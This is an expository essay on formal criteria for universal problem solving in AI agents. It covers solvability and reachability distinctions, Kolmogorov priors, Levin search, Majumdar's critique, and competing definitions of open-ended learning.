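# Universal problem-solving criteria for open-ended agents

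## What the criterion asks and the model in which it is stated

A universal problem-solving criterion is a standard for judging agents, which are systems that act and then observe what happens, such as robots, programs or animals. An agent meets the criterion if, given enough time, it solves every solvable problem in the environment it can reach. The idea comes from the theory of artificial intelligence, where it most often describes the field's final goal. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) want an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that "can solve any solvable task" and that people can steer toward the particular task they have in mind. The criterion includes only the first of these requirements.

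The criterion can be illustrated by an agent in a building full of locked doors. Some doors need a key from another room, some have a keypad, and a few are only painted on the wall and will never open. The criterion requires nothing of the agent at the painted doors, but the agent must open each of the others at some point. It may take the doors in any order, spend years on the wrong ones, and succeed by theory or by luck.

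People probably do not meet this standard. The web essay *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from the site If Anyone Builds It, calls human intelligence general but not universal, because people cannot learn to do everything that is physically doable. Its example is chess, which no unaided human plays as well as the best programs, at least within the time limits of a game. The criterion has no time limit, however, and someone with a billion years to spend on each move might do very well.

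### The agent and its environment

The standard model is a loop in which, each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and the agent sends back an action. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate it with a game. Someone tosses two coins, and before they settle a player guesses how many heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, and the observation is how the coins landed. The environment is whatever tosses the coins and pays out.

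The *history* is the sequence of observations and actions so far, o₁a₁o₂a₂…, up to the latest observation. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) defines the set of possible histories as all finite sequences of this kind, with zero observation-action pairs, one pair, two pairs, and so on. The number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. With two possible observations and two possible actions, there are more than a million histories of ten cycles, and an agent experiences exactly one of them.

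A *policy*, written π, is a rule that takes a history and gives the next action, or a probability for each action. An *environment*, written e, is a rule that takes a history and an action and gives a probability for each next observation. In the coin game with fair coins, e assigns probability one half to one head and one quarter each to no heads and two heads. A policy can ignore the history, as "always guess one" does, or use it, for example by keeping a tally and changing the guess if the coins look biased. The model doesn't specify how the policy or the environment works inside, so π could be a neural network or a person pressing buttons.

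Most of the theory restricts attention to *computable* environments, those whose probabilities some program can calculate. Legg and Hutter give two reasons. Some environments in the unrestricted class have no finite description, so nobody could run a test in them on a computer, and most have so little structure that there is nothing in them to learn. Computable environments can still be random. One that tosses fair coins is computable because a very short program can assign each outcome a probability of one half, even though no program can predict the outcomes. The restricted class also remains infinite, with no upper limit on the complexity of its environments.

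The model contains one large idealisation. As Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, it treats the agent and environment as separate and places the agent's computation outside the environment. Nothing in the environment can therefore break the agent or interrupt its thinking. This makes a criterion about what happens in unlimited time much easier to meet, because the agent can always make another attempt.

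### Problems, tests and the basic statement

Legg and Hutter give their agent its goal through a reward, a number that arrives with every observation and that the agent tries to maximize. The criterion needs something closer to pass or fail, so here a *problem* g is a goal together with a test that takes a history and returns yes or no. For example, "Open door 14" is a problem whose test returns yes for any history in which door 14 has opened. The two set-ups are easy to convert into each other. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task as an environment plus a function that scores whole histories, and a threshold on the score turns it into a yes-or-no test.

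Sometimes the agent can run the test itself, which makes the test a *verifier*. Achille and Soatto (2025) work entirely in this setting in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*. They pair each problem instance x with a function f(x, y) that returns 1 if y is a correct solution and 0 if not. Examples are writing code that must pass a set of unit tests and proving a theorem with a proof checker. In other cases only an onlooker could tell whether the agent has succeeded, and the agent might solve a problem without knowing it.

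With these pieces the criterion takes one line:

> For every problem g solvable in environment e, there is a time t by which the agent has solved g.

If chance is involved, the natural reading is that such a time exists with probability 1, though it may differ from run to run.

The criterion is easier to satisfy if the designer knows e beforehand. Someone with the plans of the building and all its keys and codes could write a policy that opens each door in turn, assuming that opening one door never seals another. That policy would meet the criterion in that building but be useless in a different one. The interesting versions of the criterion therefore fix a class of environments, such as all the computable ones, and require a single policy to succeed in each of them without being told which one it is in.

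The order of the words matters too. The time t comes after the problem g, so each problem gets its own time, and the statement sets no limit on it. Suppose every door has a keypad that takes a code of some finite length, and the agent tries all the one-digit codes, then all the two-digit codes, and so on, at one code per second. It opens a door with a four-digit code within 11,110 tries, or a little over three hours. A twelve-digit code may take it 35,000 years. The agent eventually opens every door, but no single deadline covers all possible doors, because a code can have any finite length.

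Leaving out time is a serious omission. Achille and Soatto observe that an agent with a verifier can always find a solution, if one exists, by listing candidates and checking each, provided it can wait for a time exponential in the solution's length. On their account, only speed then separates a good solver from a bad one. Legg and Hutter had similarly remarked that an agent that only has to succeed in the very long run may need hardly any intelligence, since trying a vast number of possible solutions might be enough.

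Because the criterion sets no time limit, no experiment can refute a claim that a policy meets it either. An agent that has failed to open a door for a thousand years may still open it tomorrow. Settling whether a policy meets the criterion therefore requires a proof about the policy rather than a benchmark.

### Inference, priors and Kolmogorov complexity

*Inference* is the use of past observations to form expectations about what the agent has not yet observed. Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic probability* describes the problem as it is usually posed, which is to decide which of a set of hypotheses most likely produced some data D. Bayes's rule gives the probability of each hypothesis h as P(h | D) = P(D | h) P(h) / P(D). The probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data is therefore proportional to its probability beforehand times the probability of the data under that hypothesis. The agent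 that types codes in numerical order has to remember its place, but it does not infer, because it doesn't use its failed attempts to form expectations about which code will work.

The term P(h) in Bayes's rule is the *prior*, the weight the agent gives each hypothesis before any experience. In the coin game, the agent might consider two hypotheses: the coins are fair, or each lands heads 80 percent of the time. If the biased hypothesis has a prior of one in ten, three tosses in a row that each show two heads raise its probability to about 65 percent, and the best guess for the next toss changes from one head to two. With a prior of one in a million, the agent needs fifteen such tosses before bias is more likely than not. With a prior of zero, the probability stays at zero whatever the agent sees. A low prior on the true hypothesis therefore slows learning, and a prior of zero can prevent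 it. This is why Cohen and colleagues have to assume, for the results about their own agent, that the true environment has a prior weight above zero.

An agent needs a prior as well as data, because too many hypotheses fit any finite record. Legg and Hutter use the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which nearly everyone continues with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. People prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, an instance of Occam's razor. The word "prior" can also mean a weighting of programs or candidate solutions. In that sense, an agent that tries short codes before long ones has a prior over codes, even though it makes no inferences.

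*Kolmogorov complexity* is a numerical measure of how simple an object is. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a chosen universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A string of a trillion random bits almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Hutter (2007) explains in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that switching to another universal computer changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, though for short strings that constant can outweigh everything else. No program can compute K(x) for every x. One can approach K(x) from above by finding shorter and shorter programs for x, but some still shorter program may be running without having halted, and there is no general way to tell whether it ever will.

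Complexity can be used to define a prior. Each hypothesis h gets the weight 2^(−K(h)), so every additional bit of description halves the weight. The weights add up to no more than 1 over the whole infinite set. Every computable environment gets a weight above zero, which makes the prior attractive to someone who wants a guarantee across all of them. However, the agent can no longer calculate its prior exactly.

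### Where the ambition comes from

In June 1959 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon presented a program called the General Problem Solver at a conference in Paris, and their paper appeared in the magazine Computers and Automation (1959). They held that a solver has a problem whenever it wants some state of affairs and does not immediately know how to bring it about. Their program worked on objects and on operators that turn one object into another. In chess, for example, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves; in logic, they are formulas and rules of inference. The program compared its current object with the goal object, picked out a difference, and looked for an operator that would reduce it. A later textbook chapter, O'Reilly's *GPS*, describes the vision behind it as a single program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description. Newell, Shaw and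 Simon were more careful in their paper. They called the program "general" because the same methods served several subjects, and they wrote that success with such rules of thumb is "seldom guaranteed".

Around 1970 Leonid Levin, then working in Andrey Kolmogorov's circle in the Soviet Union, noticed that Kolmogorov's ideas about shortest programs led to a search method that solves any problem with a checkable answer and takes at most a constant factor longer than the best method for that problem. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin recalls that Kolmogorov was unimpressed and found this kind of optimality too abstract. When Levin got into trouble with the authorities, friends advised him to publish what he had while he still could. Kolmogorov let him include the optimal search in the paper, which he submitted in 1972 and which appeared in 1973.

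Levin's method searches for an answer and does not have to act in an unknown world. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) proposed an agent for that wider case, later known as AIXI, and presented it as a formal solution to the problem of unknown goal and environment. "Formal solution" here means only a rigorous definition that singles out one agent, and no computer can run that agent exactly.

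There is no agreed version of the criterion. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about seventy definitions and found no standard one. Several are about problem solving, such as Marvin Minsky's "the ability to solve hard problems", which leaves open how many problems must be solved and by when. The mathematical literature is more exact, but there is little more agreement in it. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* lists the meaning of "universal optimality" as an open question and offers several candidates.

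Majumdar argues that universal problem solving is "either mathematically impossible or conceptually empty". If the class of tasks is unrestricted, it includes undecidable questions, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever halt, and no algorithm answers all of those correctly. If the class is restricted until success becomes possible, he argues, all the content is in the restriction, and "universal" means only competence in a bounded domain. He is right that the criterion is never a property of the agent alone, since it always holds or fails relative to a class of environments and problems. But that does not make it empty, because if one policy could succeed throughout a very large class without knowing which environment and problem it faced, that would be a substantial fact about the policy.

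The other half of his dilemma is harder to answer, because the word "solvable" does not by itself exclude the undecidable questions. Whether a particular program halts has a yes-or-no answer, so one of two trivial policies, "say yes" and "say no", is correct, and the question counts as solvable. An agent with two tries could then pass every such test by saying yes and then no. Nobody would want to call that solving the halting problem, and only a stricter account of "solvable" and "solved" can rule it out.

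## What counts as solvable, reachable and solved

Whether a question such as "does this program halt?" counts as solvable depends on who has to answer it and what they know at the start. "Solvable" has at least four meanings, each stricter than the last:

- A solution *exists* if some outcome would pass the test, even if no agent can bring that outcome about.
- A problem is *achievable* if some policy passes the test in the environment as it actually is.
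- A problem is *findable* if one and the same policy passes the test in every environment that fits what the agent knows at the start.
- A problem is *computably findable* if a program can carry out that policy.

A problem can have a solution without being achievable. For example, if a door's code contains a 9 but its keypad has no 9 key, a correct code exists but nobody can type it.

Suppose a safe has a four-digit code and destroys its contents after one wrong try. If the code is 7391, the policy "type 7391" opens the safe, so the problem is achievable. But it isn't findable for someone who doesn't know the code, because they could be facing any of 10,000 different safes, and a policy that opens one destroys the contents of the other 9,999. Achievable means that every safe has a policy that opens it, while findable means that a single policy opens every safe.

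A problem can be findable even if no program can solve it. Suppose a box displays a program, asks whether it ever halts, and accepts only one answer, so an agent can't try both yes and no. Because the right answer depends only on the program displayed, some policy (a rule from histories to actions) always answers correctly. But no program can carry out that policy, as Alan Turing proved in 1936.

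| Problem | A solution exists | Achievable | Findable | Computably findable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door whose code contains a 9, on a keypad with no 9 key | yes | no | no | no |
| Safe that allows one try | yes | yes | no | no |
| Box that asks whether a program halts and accepts one answer | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Keypad door that allows any number of tries | yes | yes | yes | yes |

*General intelligence*, a GreaterWrong reference page, describes a trickier case. Someone picks a long random string and computes its hash with SHA-4096, a hypothetical, longer version of hash functions in everyday use. A hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length, and a secure one is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The same person then builds an "agent" that stores the string and returns it when asked which string has this hash. According to the page,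 no other agent that fits inside the physical universe could do this without reading the first agent's memory or tricking it into revealing the string.

The problem is achievable, since the agent with the stored string achieves it. Whether it is findable depends on what counts as an answer. If any string with the right hash counts, an agent can hash strings in order until one matches. With a 4,096-bit fingerprint, this takes around 2^4096 tries, a number with more than 1,200 digits. The search may take longer than the universe will last, but the criterion has no time limit, so the problem is computably findable and the agent has to solve it.

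If the examiner accepts only the original string, this search doesn't help. On average, about 2^5904 strings of 10,000 bits share any given hash, and the agent can't observe anything that identifies the original. Only the agent with the built-in string can then be sure of solving the problem.

A criterion that demands success on all achievable problems would therefore fail every agent, because no agent can start out with all the right secrets. The demand is reasonable only for findable problems, or for computably findable ones if the agent has to be a program.

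None of the four meanings requires anyone to know that a solution exists. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016) uses a separate term, *closed problem*, for a problem that people already know has a solution. An agent that worked only on closed problems would do well in exams, but it would skip any problem not yet known to have a solution.

### Reachable, communicating and resettable environments

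A state of the environment is *reachable* if some policy has a positive probability of reaching it from the starting state. This depends on the agent's body and tools as well as its surroundings. *The MacGyver Test* (2017), a proposal for testing the resourcefulness of machines, defines a MacGyver problem as one whose goal state the agent cannot currently reach. The agent must first recognize that the problem has no solution within its own domain, then work out whether it has one in the wider world open to agents of its kind. The criterion of reachability above already covers that wider world, because "some policy" includes policies that start by acquiring a tool, such as a stick.

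Requiring only a positive probability of reaching a state is a weak condition. Suppose the only way into a room is over a bridge that permanently collapses half the time. The room is reachable, but even the best policy fails in half of all runs. One remedy is to count only *controllable* states, which some policy reaches reliably within a bounded expected number of steps.

Another remedy is to compare the agent with the best possible policy, as *General agents contain world models* (2025) does. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any policy has, where δ is the failure rate. With δ = 0.1, the agent must get across the bridge in at least 45 percent of runs. The best policy is the one that suits the actual environment, so it may succeed more often than any policy the agent could find.

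An environment is *communicating* if every state is reachable from every other state. It is *resettable* if the agent always has a way to return to the starting state, like a video game with a restart button. If every state is reachable from the start, a resettable environment is also communicating, because the agent can go back to the start and from there to any other state. A communicating environment also has a way back to the start from every state, but the agent may have to discover it.

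Resets change which problems are findable. If the agent can restart the game after each wrong code, the safe that allows one try works like an ordinary keypad, and an agent that remembers which codes it has tried can go through the rest. If the restart also wipes the agent's memory, a deterministic agent will enter the same wrong code every time, while an agent that picks codes at random will still open the safe eventually.

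Full resets are rare outside games, simulators and proof checkers. Many environments also contain traps, which are states that put some previously solvable problem permanently out of reach.

### Problems that exclude each other

Even an agent that knows everything about its environment may be unable to solve every solvable problem in it. Suppose a key fits both door A and door B but snaps in the first lock it opens. "Open door A" and "open door B" are each solvable, even in the strictest sense, but no agent can open both, so no agent can meet the criterion here if we read it literally.

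Using an object and keeping it can conflict in the same way, depending on the timing. An agent with one match can pass both the test "the match is unburnt at noon" and the test "the match has burnt" by waiting until after noon to strike it. If the second test were instead "the match burns before noon", the agent couldn't pass both. "The match never burns" isn't a problem in the relevant sense, because no finite history can show that it is true.

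If any test on histories counts as a problem, such conflicts are everywhere. For example, "the agent's first action is to turn left" and "the agent's first action is to turn right" are each solvable wherever both moves are available, but no agent can solve both. So the criterion has to limit which problems count.

Requiring an agent to solve only the problems still solvable from its current state is far too lenient, because the agent could meet that requirement by burning the building down, leaving no doors to open. A better limit is to count only problems of the form "reach this state at some time". In a finite communicating environment, these problems never exclude each other, since the agent can always go on from one state to the next. A reset that restores the key has a similar effect, because the agent can open door A, start again and open door B, though it never has both doors open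 at once.

The other solution is to pose one problem at a time. The definition in *General agents contain world models* measures each goal from the starting state, so a key that breaks in one door is intact when the next goal is tested. The agent then has to be able to solve any one of the problems, rather than all of them in a single run, which is arguably closer to what people want from a general problem solver. However, a single run can no longer show whether the agent meets the standard.

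### Solved once and solved for good

*Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* counts a task as successful once the world's history contains a path that solved the problem. The basic statement of the criterion has the same low standard. A stricter one could require the agent to recognise its success, to be able to repeat it on demand, or never to lose that ability.

An agent that picks every move at random, with no memory and no goal, shows how little the low standard requires. The agent is in a finite communicating environment with n states, and it makes each available move with probability at least p. For simplicity, each move from a given state always has the same effect.

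Wherever the wanderer is, some route of at most n − 1 moves leads to any given state, and it happens to take that route with probability at least p^(n−1). If it doesn't, it ends up somewhere else, from which there is another such route. The chance that it misses the state k times in a row is at most (1 − p^(n−1))^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows. So the wanderer visits every state with probability 1, and by the same reasoning it eventually carries out every finite sequence of moves. (The environment has to be finite, since on an endless three-dimensional grid a random walk will probably never return even to its starting point.)

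The wanderer thus solves every problem of the form "reach this state", but it doesn't get faster with experience. In a row of ten rooms, where it steps left or right with equal chance and turns back at the ends, it takes 81 steps on average to get from room 1 to room 10, compared with nine for an agent that knows the way. After a million visits to room 10, the same trip still takes it 81 steps on average. It also leaves room 10 as soon as it arrives, because it doesn't register that it has got there.

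An agent with a verifier can easily recognise success, but an agent without one may be unable to tell that its answer is right. Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2016), in *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems*, study learners that receive true observations one at a time and have to answer a question about the world. They call the question solvable if some learner eventually settles on the right answer, however long that takes.

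In one of their examples, the possible states are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each observation puts an upper limit on the true number. The learner guesses the lowest limit it has seen. If the true number is 7, the observation "at most 7" will arrive at some point, and the guess will stay at 7 from then on. But the learner cannot know that it has finished, because "at most 6" might still arrive.

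If the observations give lower limits on the true number instead of upper ones, and that number may be infinite, no learner settles on the right answer in every case. A learner that is right when the number is 7 must settle on 7 after finitely many observations, and the same observations could occur if the number were infinite. Further observations would then move the learner to 8, then 9, and so on without end.

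A useful definition of a *capability*, the ability to repeat a success on demand, has to mention speed. Even the wanderer, which never improves, will always get back to room 10, and its average time for doing so is bounded. For example, one could say that an agent has a capability if it can solve the problem much faster than it did the first time, or nearly as fast as the best policy could.

Achille and Soatto show that, for solvers with a verifier, the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information, in bits, that the agent's past data share with the solution. A random twelve-digit door code contains about 40 bits, so an agent that has written it down can open the door about a trillion times faster than one that has to search for the code again. Achille and Soatto call models at the other extreme "savants", because they find solutions by brute force and learn no strategy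 they could use elsewhere.

An agent can also lose a capability, for example if its notebook only has room for a hundred codes or someone changes the locks. No agent with finite memory can store the codes of infinitely many unrelated doors, even if it opens each door once.

### A time for each problem

If there are finitely many problems, it makes no difference whether each has its own deadline or all of them share one, because the latest deadline will do for all. With infinitely many problems, it can make a difference. Suppose an endless corridor has an unlocked door after every metre, and the agent walks one metre per cycle, opening each door as it passes. It opens door n in cycle n, so each door has a time by which it is open. But at any time t, infinitely many doors are still closed, starting with door t + 1, so the proportion the agent has opened is always zero. A cleverer agent could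 not do better, because it would still have to reach each door before opening it.

If the doors have keypads, the agent also has to divide its effort among them. If the first door is only a painting, an agent that must open it before moving on never reaches the second. The agent can avoid this by working in rounds, so that by the end of round k it has tried the first k codes on each of the first k doors. Every combination of door and code is then eventually tried, and the agent never has to decide which doors are paintings.

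This method is slow because the agent may make up to k² tries in k rounds. At one try per second, a four-digit code that takes about three hours to find on a single door may take more than three years this way, not counting walking time.

When an agent acts randomly, it can solve each problem with probability 1 and still never solve all of them in a single run. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons in every cycle, and for each infinite sequence of presses there is a problem "depart from this sequence at some point". An agent that tosses a coin each time solves any one of these problems with probability 1. But in every run, any agent, random or not, leaves exactly one problem unsolved, the one for the sequence it actually produces.

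This can happen only because there are too many infinite sequences to put in a list, even an infinite one. If the problems can be listed, an agent that solves each with probability 1 also has probability 1 of solving them all.

### Is the criterion impossible or empty?

With these distinctions, we can test Majumdar's dilemma. The dilemma is that universal problem solving is impossible if the class of tasks includes undecidable questions, and an empty claim if the class covers only a bounded domain where success is possible.

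A criterion could require success only at solvable problems. If "solvable" means achievable, no algorithm can meet this criterion. For example, suppose a box displays a program and the agent must say whether it halts. A correct answer is achievable for every program, but no algorithm gets all of them right. Defining "solvable" as computably findable excludes the box but keeps every problem that has a solution the agent can check, provided the environment lets it keep trying. An agent can solve all of these by listing candidates and checking each one.

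An agent can still solve part of the halting problem. "Find the number of steps after which this program halts" has a checkable answer whenever the program halts, because anyone can run the program and count the steps. An agent that runs all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, eventually solves every solvable problem of this kind. It never has to identify the programs that run forever, just as the agent in the corridor never has to identify the paintings. The criterion doesn't require sorting the solvable problems from the unsolvable ones, which no algorithm could do.

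So the first half of the dilemma is not an objection to the restricted criterion. The second half is partly right. "Problems with a checkable solution" is hardly a bounded domain in the way that chess is, because it includes theorems, door codes and hashes as well as chess puzzles. However, plain enumeration is enough to meet the criterion, so the agent needs very little skill. The criterion is therefore close to empty, but because it has no time limit rather than because of the restriction.

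A theorem that covers only solvable problems can also be far from trivial. Baltag and colleagues prove that one type of method can answer every question that is solvable in their sense. The learner ranks the possible states by plausibility before it observes anything, and then always believes whatever holds in the most plausible states that fit its observations. The theorem is limited in that different questions may need different rankings and the learner doesn't have to be computable.

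Majumdar also objects to any standard that requires success at every task. Adding a single task that an otherwise perfect agent fails can make it a failure overall, so such a standard cannot measure degrees of generality. Majumdar prefers an average over a stated distribution of tasks. An agent that succeeds at 999 of 1,000 equally likely tasks has an average score of 0.999 but a worst-case score of zero. Restricting the class to solvable tasks rules out adding unsolvable ones, but the criterion is still all-or-nothing.

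The online note *general intelligence is not that definite* argues that general problem-solving ability is better treated as a matter of degree, and that any threshold on the scale looks arbitrary. The criterion's threshold, solving everything solvable, isn't arbitrary, but it gives strange results. The note compares a human with a Jupiter-sized computer running a naive program search, and describes the human as much better at finding good ways to think and using them. Yet with unlimited time, a naive search through all candidates would meet the criterion for checkable problems, while the human probably would not.

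### Task completeness and cognitive completeness

*A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to defining the criterion explicitly. It describes an agent by its cognitive architecture C, its skills U and its values V, such as health and wealth. The agent represents a scene as a *parse graph*, a diagram of objects and the relations between them, such as "the pot is on the stove". It then imagines future parse graphs in which its values would be higher and looks for a way to reach them.

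An agent has *task completeness* if it can find every future parse graph that would increase its values, along with a path to each from the present one. In an example from He and colleagues, a kitchen agent can so far only wash vegetables. It has task completeness if it has the potential to learn chopping and cooking and to improve after failures, so that it will eventually make a delicious meal "regardless of how long the process takes".

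This is the same kind of eventual guarantee as in the criterion, but for a different set of problems. Only things that would raise the agent's own values count, so an agent that wants little can easily be complete. He and colleagues discuss monkeys, which are physically able to strike stones or wood together in ways that would eventually produce fire, but which don't recognise that fire is worth having. Making fire is then an achievable problem that the monkeys never solve, but it counts against their task completeness only if fire would serve the values they already have. The definition only requires the agent to find a path to each improvement, so an agent with a single breakable key can still meet it by having one plan for door A and another for door B.

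*Cognitive completeness* concerns what the agent can represent. A system has it for a given scene if, for every parse graph that a person might reasonably form of the scene, some setting of the system's parameters produces that graph. This resembles "achievable" more than "findable", because a suitable setting can exist even if no learning process finds it. The word "reasonably" also narrows the criterion considerably. He et al. use it to exclude actions such as dismantling the entire kitchen, but that might be the only way to recover a ring that has fallen behind the cupboards.

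The mathematical results in He and colleagues' paper mostly concern convergence, meaning whether C, U and V eventually stop changing. None of them proves that any agent is complete in either sense. He and colleagues call the question of where learning ends the "stopping problem", by analogy with the halting problem. Learning may stop because the agent's skills have reached a limit, as when a monkey cannot learn to fly because it has no wings. It may also stop because the agent sees no value in learning more, or because the agent, given its architecture, finds nothing further to improve.

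In one model, the three components move downhill on a fixed landscape and, under suitable conditions, come to rest at a low point. This convergence does not imply that the agent has solved anything, since an agent that never learns has converged from the start.

Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, regard the stopping problem as a design fault. As they read it, V is a fixed list of values that the agent can only switch on and off, so the agent eventually runs out of reasons to learn. They propose giving the agent a standing instruction to construct new purposes whenever the old ones run out or conflict. Their reading is a little harsh, since He and colleagues describe values that expand from self-interest to concern for other people and society. But He and colleagues don't explain how an agent would come up with a value that nobody around it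 already has.

An agent could meet the universal criterion without inventing any purposes. The criterion counts problems whether or not the agent cares about them, so the agent could work through an endless list of every test a program can run.

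## Endless novelty compared with solving every solvable problem

An agent working through an endless list of problems can keep solving new ones forever and still never solve some that are solvable. Researchers call a process *open-ended* if it never stops producing new things, and some see this as the route to general problem solving. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that any artificial superhuman intelligence must have this property.

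### Four definitions of open-endedness

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) defines a process as open-ended, from an observer's perspective, if for every time t it later produces something the observer finds new. New items may be a thousand years apart, but there can be no last one. An open-ended process therefore produces infinitely many different items, so a finite set of goals is not enough for open-endedness.

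An agent that counts to 1, then to 2, then to 3 meets this definition if the observer regards each number as new. So does a vehicle that aims for higher and higher speeds, approaching its top speed without reaching it. Sigaud and colleagues don't want to count such cases. They suggest requiring a more demanding observer, or a process that keeps generating new kinds of goals as well as new goals.

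Hughes and colleagues make the observer more precise. The observer sees a series of artifacts, such as aircraft designs, and uses the ones up to time t to predict the one at a later time T. Call the expected error of this prediction ℓ(t, T). The series is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

- *Novelty*: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). An observer who stopped learning at time t would find some later artifact harder to predict.
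- *Learnability*: if t < t′ < T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the series always improves the prediction.

Counting fails the novelty condition, because an observer who has learned the rule makes no prediction errors. A television showing random noise fails it too, because nothing gets harder to predict once the observer knows the noise's statistics. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, the surprises may continue, but the old channels don't help the observer predict the new ones.

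Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. In an example from Hughes and colleagues, a series of aircraft designs is open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which can't learn from the designs, or for an alien who finds nothing new in them. The time scale matters too. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, kept showing new abilities for about a month before the novelty began to level off.

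Another criterion is whether the agent has to keep learning. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a continual learning problem as one in which "the best agents never stop learning". To make this exact, it describes the agent as switching among a chosen set of basic policies, such as all possible settings of a neural network. The agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it behaves like a single policy from this set.

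In one experiment, a learner moved through a maze that had a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of changing into another of ten mazes. A learner that kept adjusting at a constant rate earned more reward than one whose adjustments shrank to zero.

Sigaud and colleagues object that a continual learner may never produce anything new, because it can cycle through the same few policies. Suppose a door's code changes at random between 1111 and 2222. If the basic policies are "type 1111" and "type 2222", the best agent switches between them forever. If they also include "try the code that worked last, then the other one", the best agent can adopt that policy and stop learning. Abel and colleagues accept that their definition depends on the choice of basic policies, but argue that limits on memory and computing power narrow this choice in practice.

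Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, point out that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They therefore ask how much an agent has to know about its environment to reach a given level of reward. They work with *bandits*, environments in which the agent repeatedly picks an action A and receives a reward that depends on an unknown quantity θ and on chance. The *bit-equivalent* of an expected reward ρ is

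> B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing A that earn at least ρ on average.

Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information between θ and A, which measures how much one could learn about the environment by seeing which action the agent picks. The environment is open-ended if some agent's average bit-equivalent over the first T turns grows at least in proportion to T.

A machine with eight levers is not open-ended, because it takes at most three bits to name the best lever. A single pull might reveal a payout with infinitely many decimal places, but almost none of that information helps in choosing a lever. Even infinitely many levers do not make the machine open-ended if their average payouts are independent draws from the same distribution, because the bit-equivalent then grows no faster than the logarithm of T.

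Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended environment, the "insatiable linear bandit", amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch has a hidden value drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so only about 16 percent are worth turning on. On each turn, the agent turns on finitely many switches and receives the sum of their values, plus noise. Learning a switch's value adds about 0.08 to the agent's expected reward, because the agent can then turn that switch on only if its value is positive. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an agent can keep improving at the required rate by studying the first m switches and gradually raising m. If m is fixed, the agent eventually has nothing useful left to learn.

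The definition so far covers only bandits, where actions have no lasting effects, such as leaving a door open or breaking a key.

### Endless learning and complete coverage

Suppose an agent could learn any skill on an infinite list, but learns only skills 2, 4, 6 and so on forever. It always has a new skill to come, so it is open-ended by Sigaud and colleagues' definition. It can also meet Hughes and colleagues' definition if its later skills are harder to predict but build on earlier ones. However, it never learns the odd-numbered skills, and missing even one skill it could learn is enough to fail the universal problem-solving criterion.

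The row of switches is an even clearer example. An agent could use Zhu and Van Roy's method but ignore every odd-numbered switch. The even-numbered switches form an endless row with the same distribution of values, so this agent's expected reward is exactly the same as if it used the whole row. By their measure it loses nothing, even though it never learns whether switch 1 is worth turning on.

An agent can also solve every solvable problem without being open-ended, because open-endedness requires it to keep doing new things. For example, an agent in a building with ten rooms and twenty doors might learn every code and every route, and then stop learning. It can solve every solvable problem there on demand, which meets even a strict version of the criterion, but it does nothing new from then on.

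The two ideas overlap when there are infinitely many solvable problems. If an agent solves only finitely many per cycle but eventually solves each one, it must keep solving new ones forever. This makes it open-ended for an observer who regards each solved problem as new. Other observers may disagree, because the agent that opens doors along the endless corridor is completely predictable.

Such an agent may not need to keep learning. Someone who has learned long addition can add any two numbers, an infinite set of problems, without learning anything more. Sigaud and colleagues note that in an unchanging environment, an agent may become able to achieve any later goal on the first attempt.

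### What a fixed set of building blocks can reach

Long addition works for infinitely many sums because it combines a few simple steps in a repeatable way. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) bases its account of open-endedness on this idea. The framework has a finite set P of primitives, such as comparing two things or retrieving a memory, and a set C of ways to combine them, such as sequencing, branching and recursion. The *closure* L(P, C) is everything an agent can build by applying C to P repeatedly. If C includes a recursive operation and the agent can reuse its intermediate results, the closure is infinite. The paper's simplest example is the natural numbers, which are the closure of 0 under "add one".

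An infinite closure can still have gaps. For example, the closure of 0 under "add two" is infinite but contains no odd numbers. Momennejad and Raileanu agree that size is not enough and ask for the smallest P and C whose closure covers "the relevant space of tasks".

If P and C form a universal programming language, the closure contains a solution to every problem that a program can solve. A slightly weaker language may not be enough. One example is a language with arithmetic, branching and loops, where every loop must fix its number of rounds before it starts. All programs in this language halt, so if they are listed as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the function that runs pₙ on the input n and adds 1 is computable. But no program on the list computes it, because its answer for n differs from that of pₙ.

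Adding loops that run until some condition holds makes the language universal. The argument then fails, because some programs on the list never halt.

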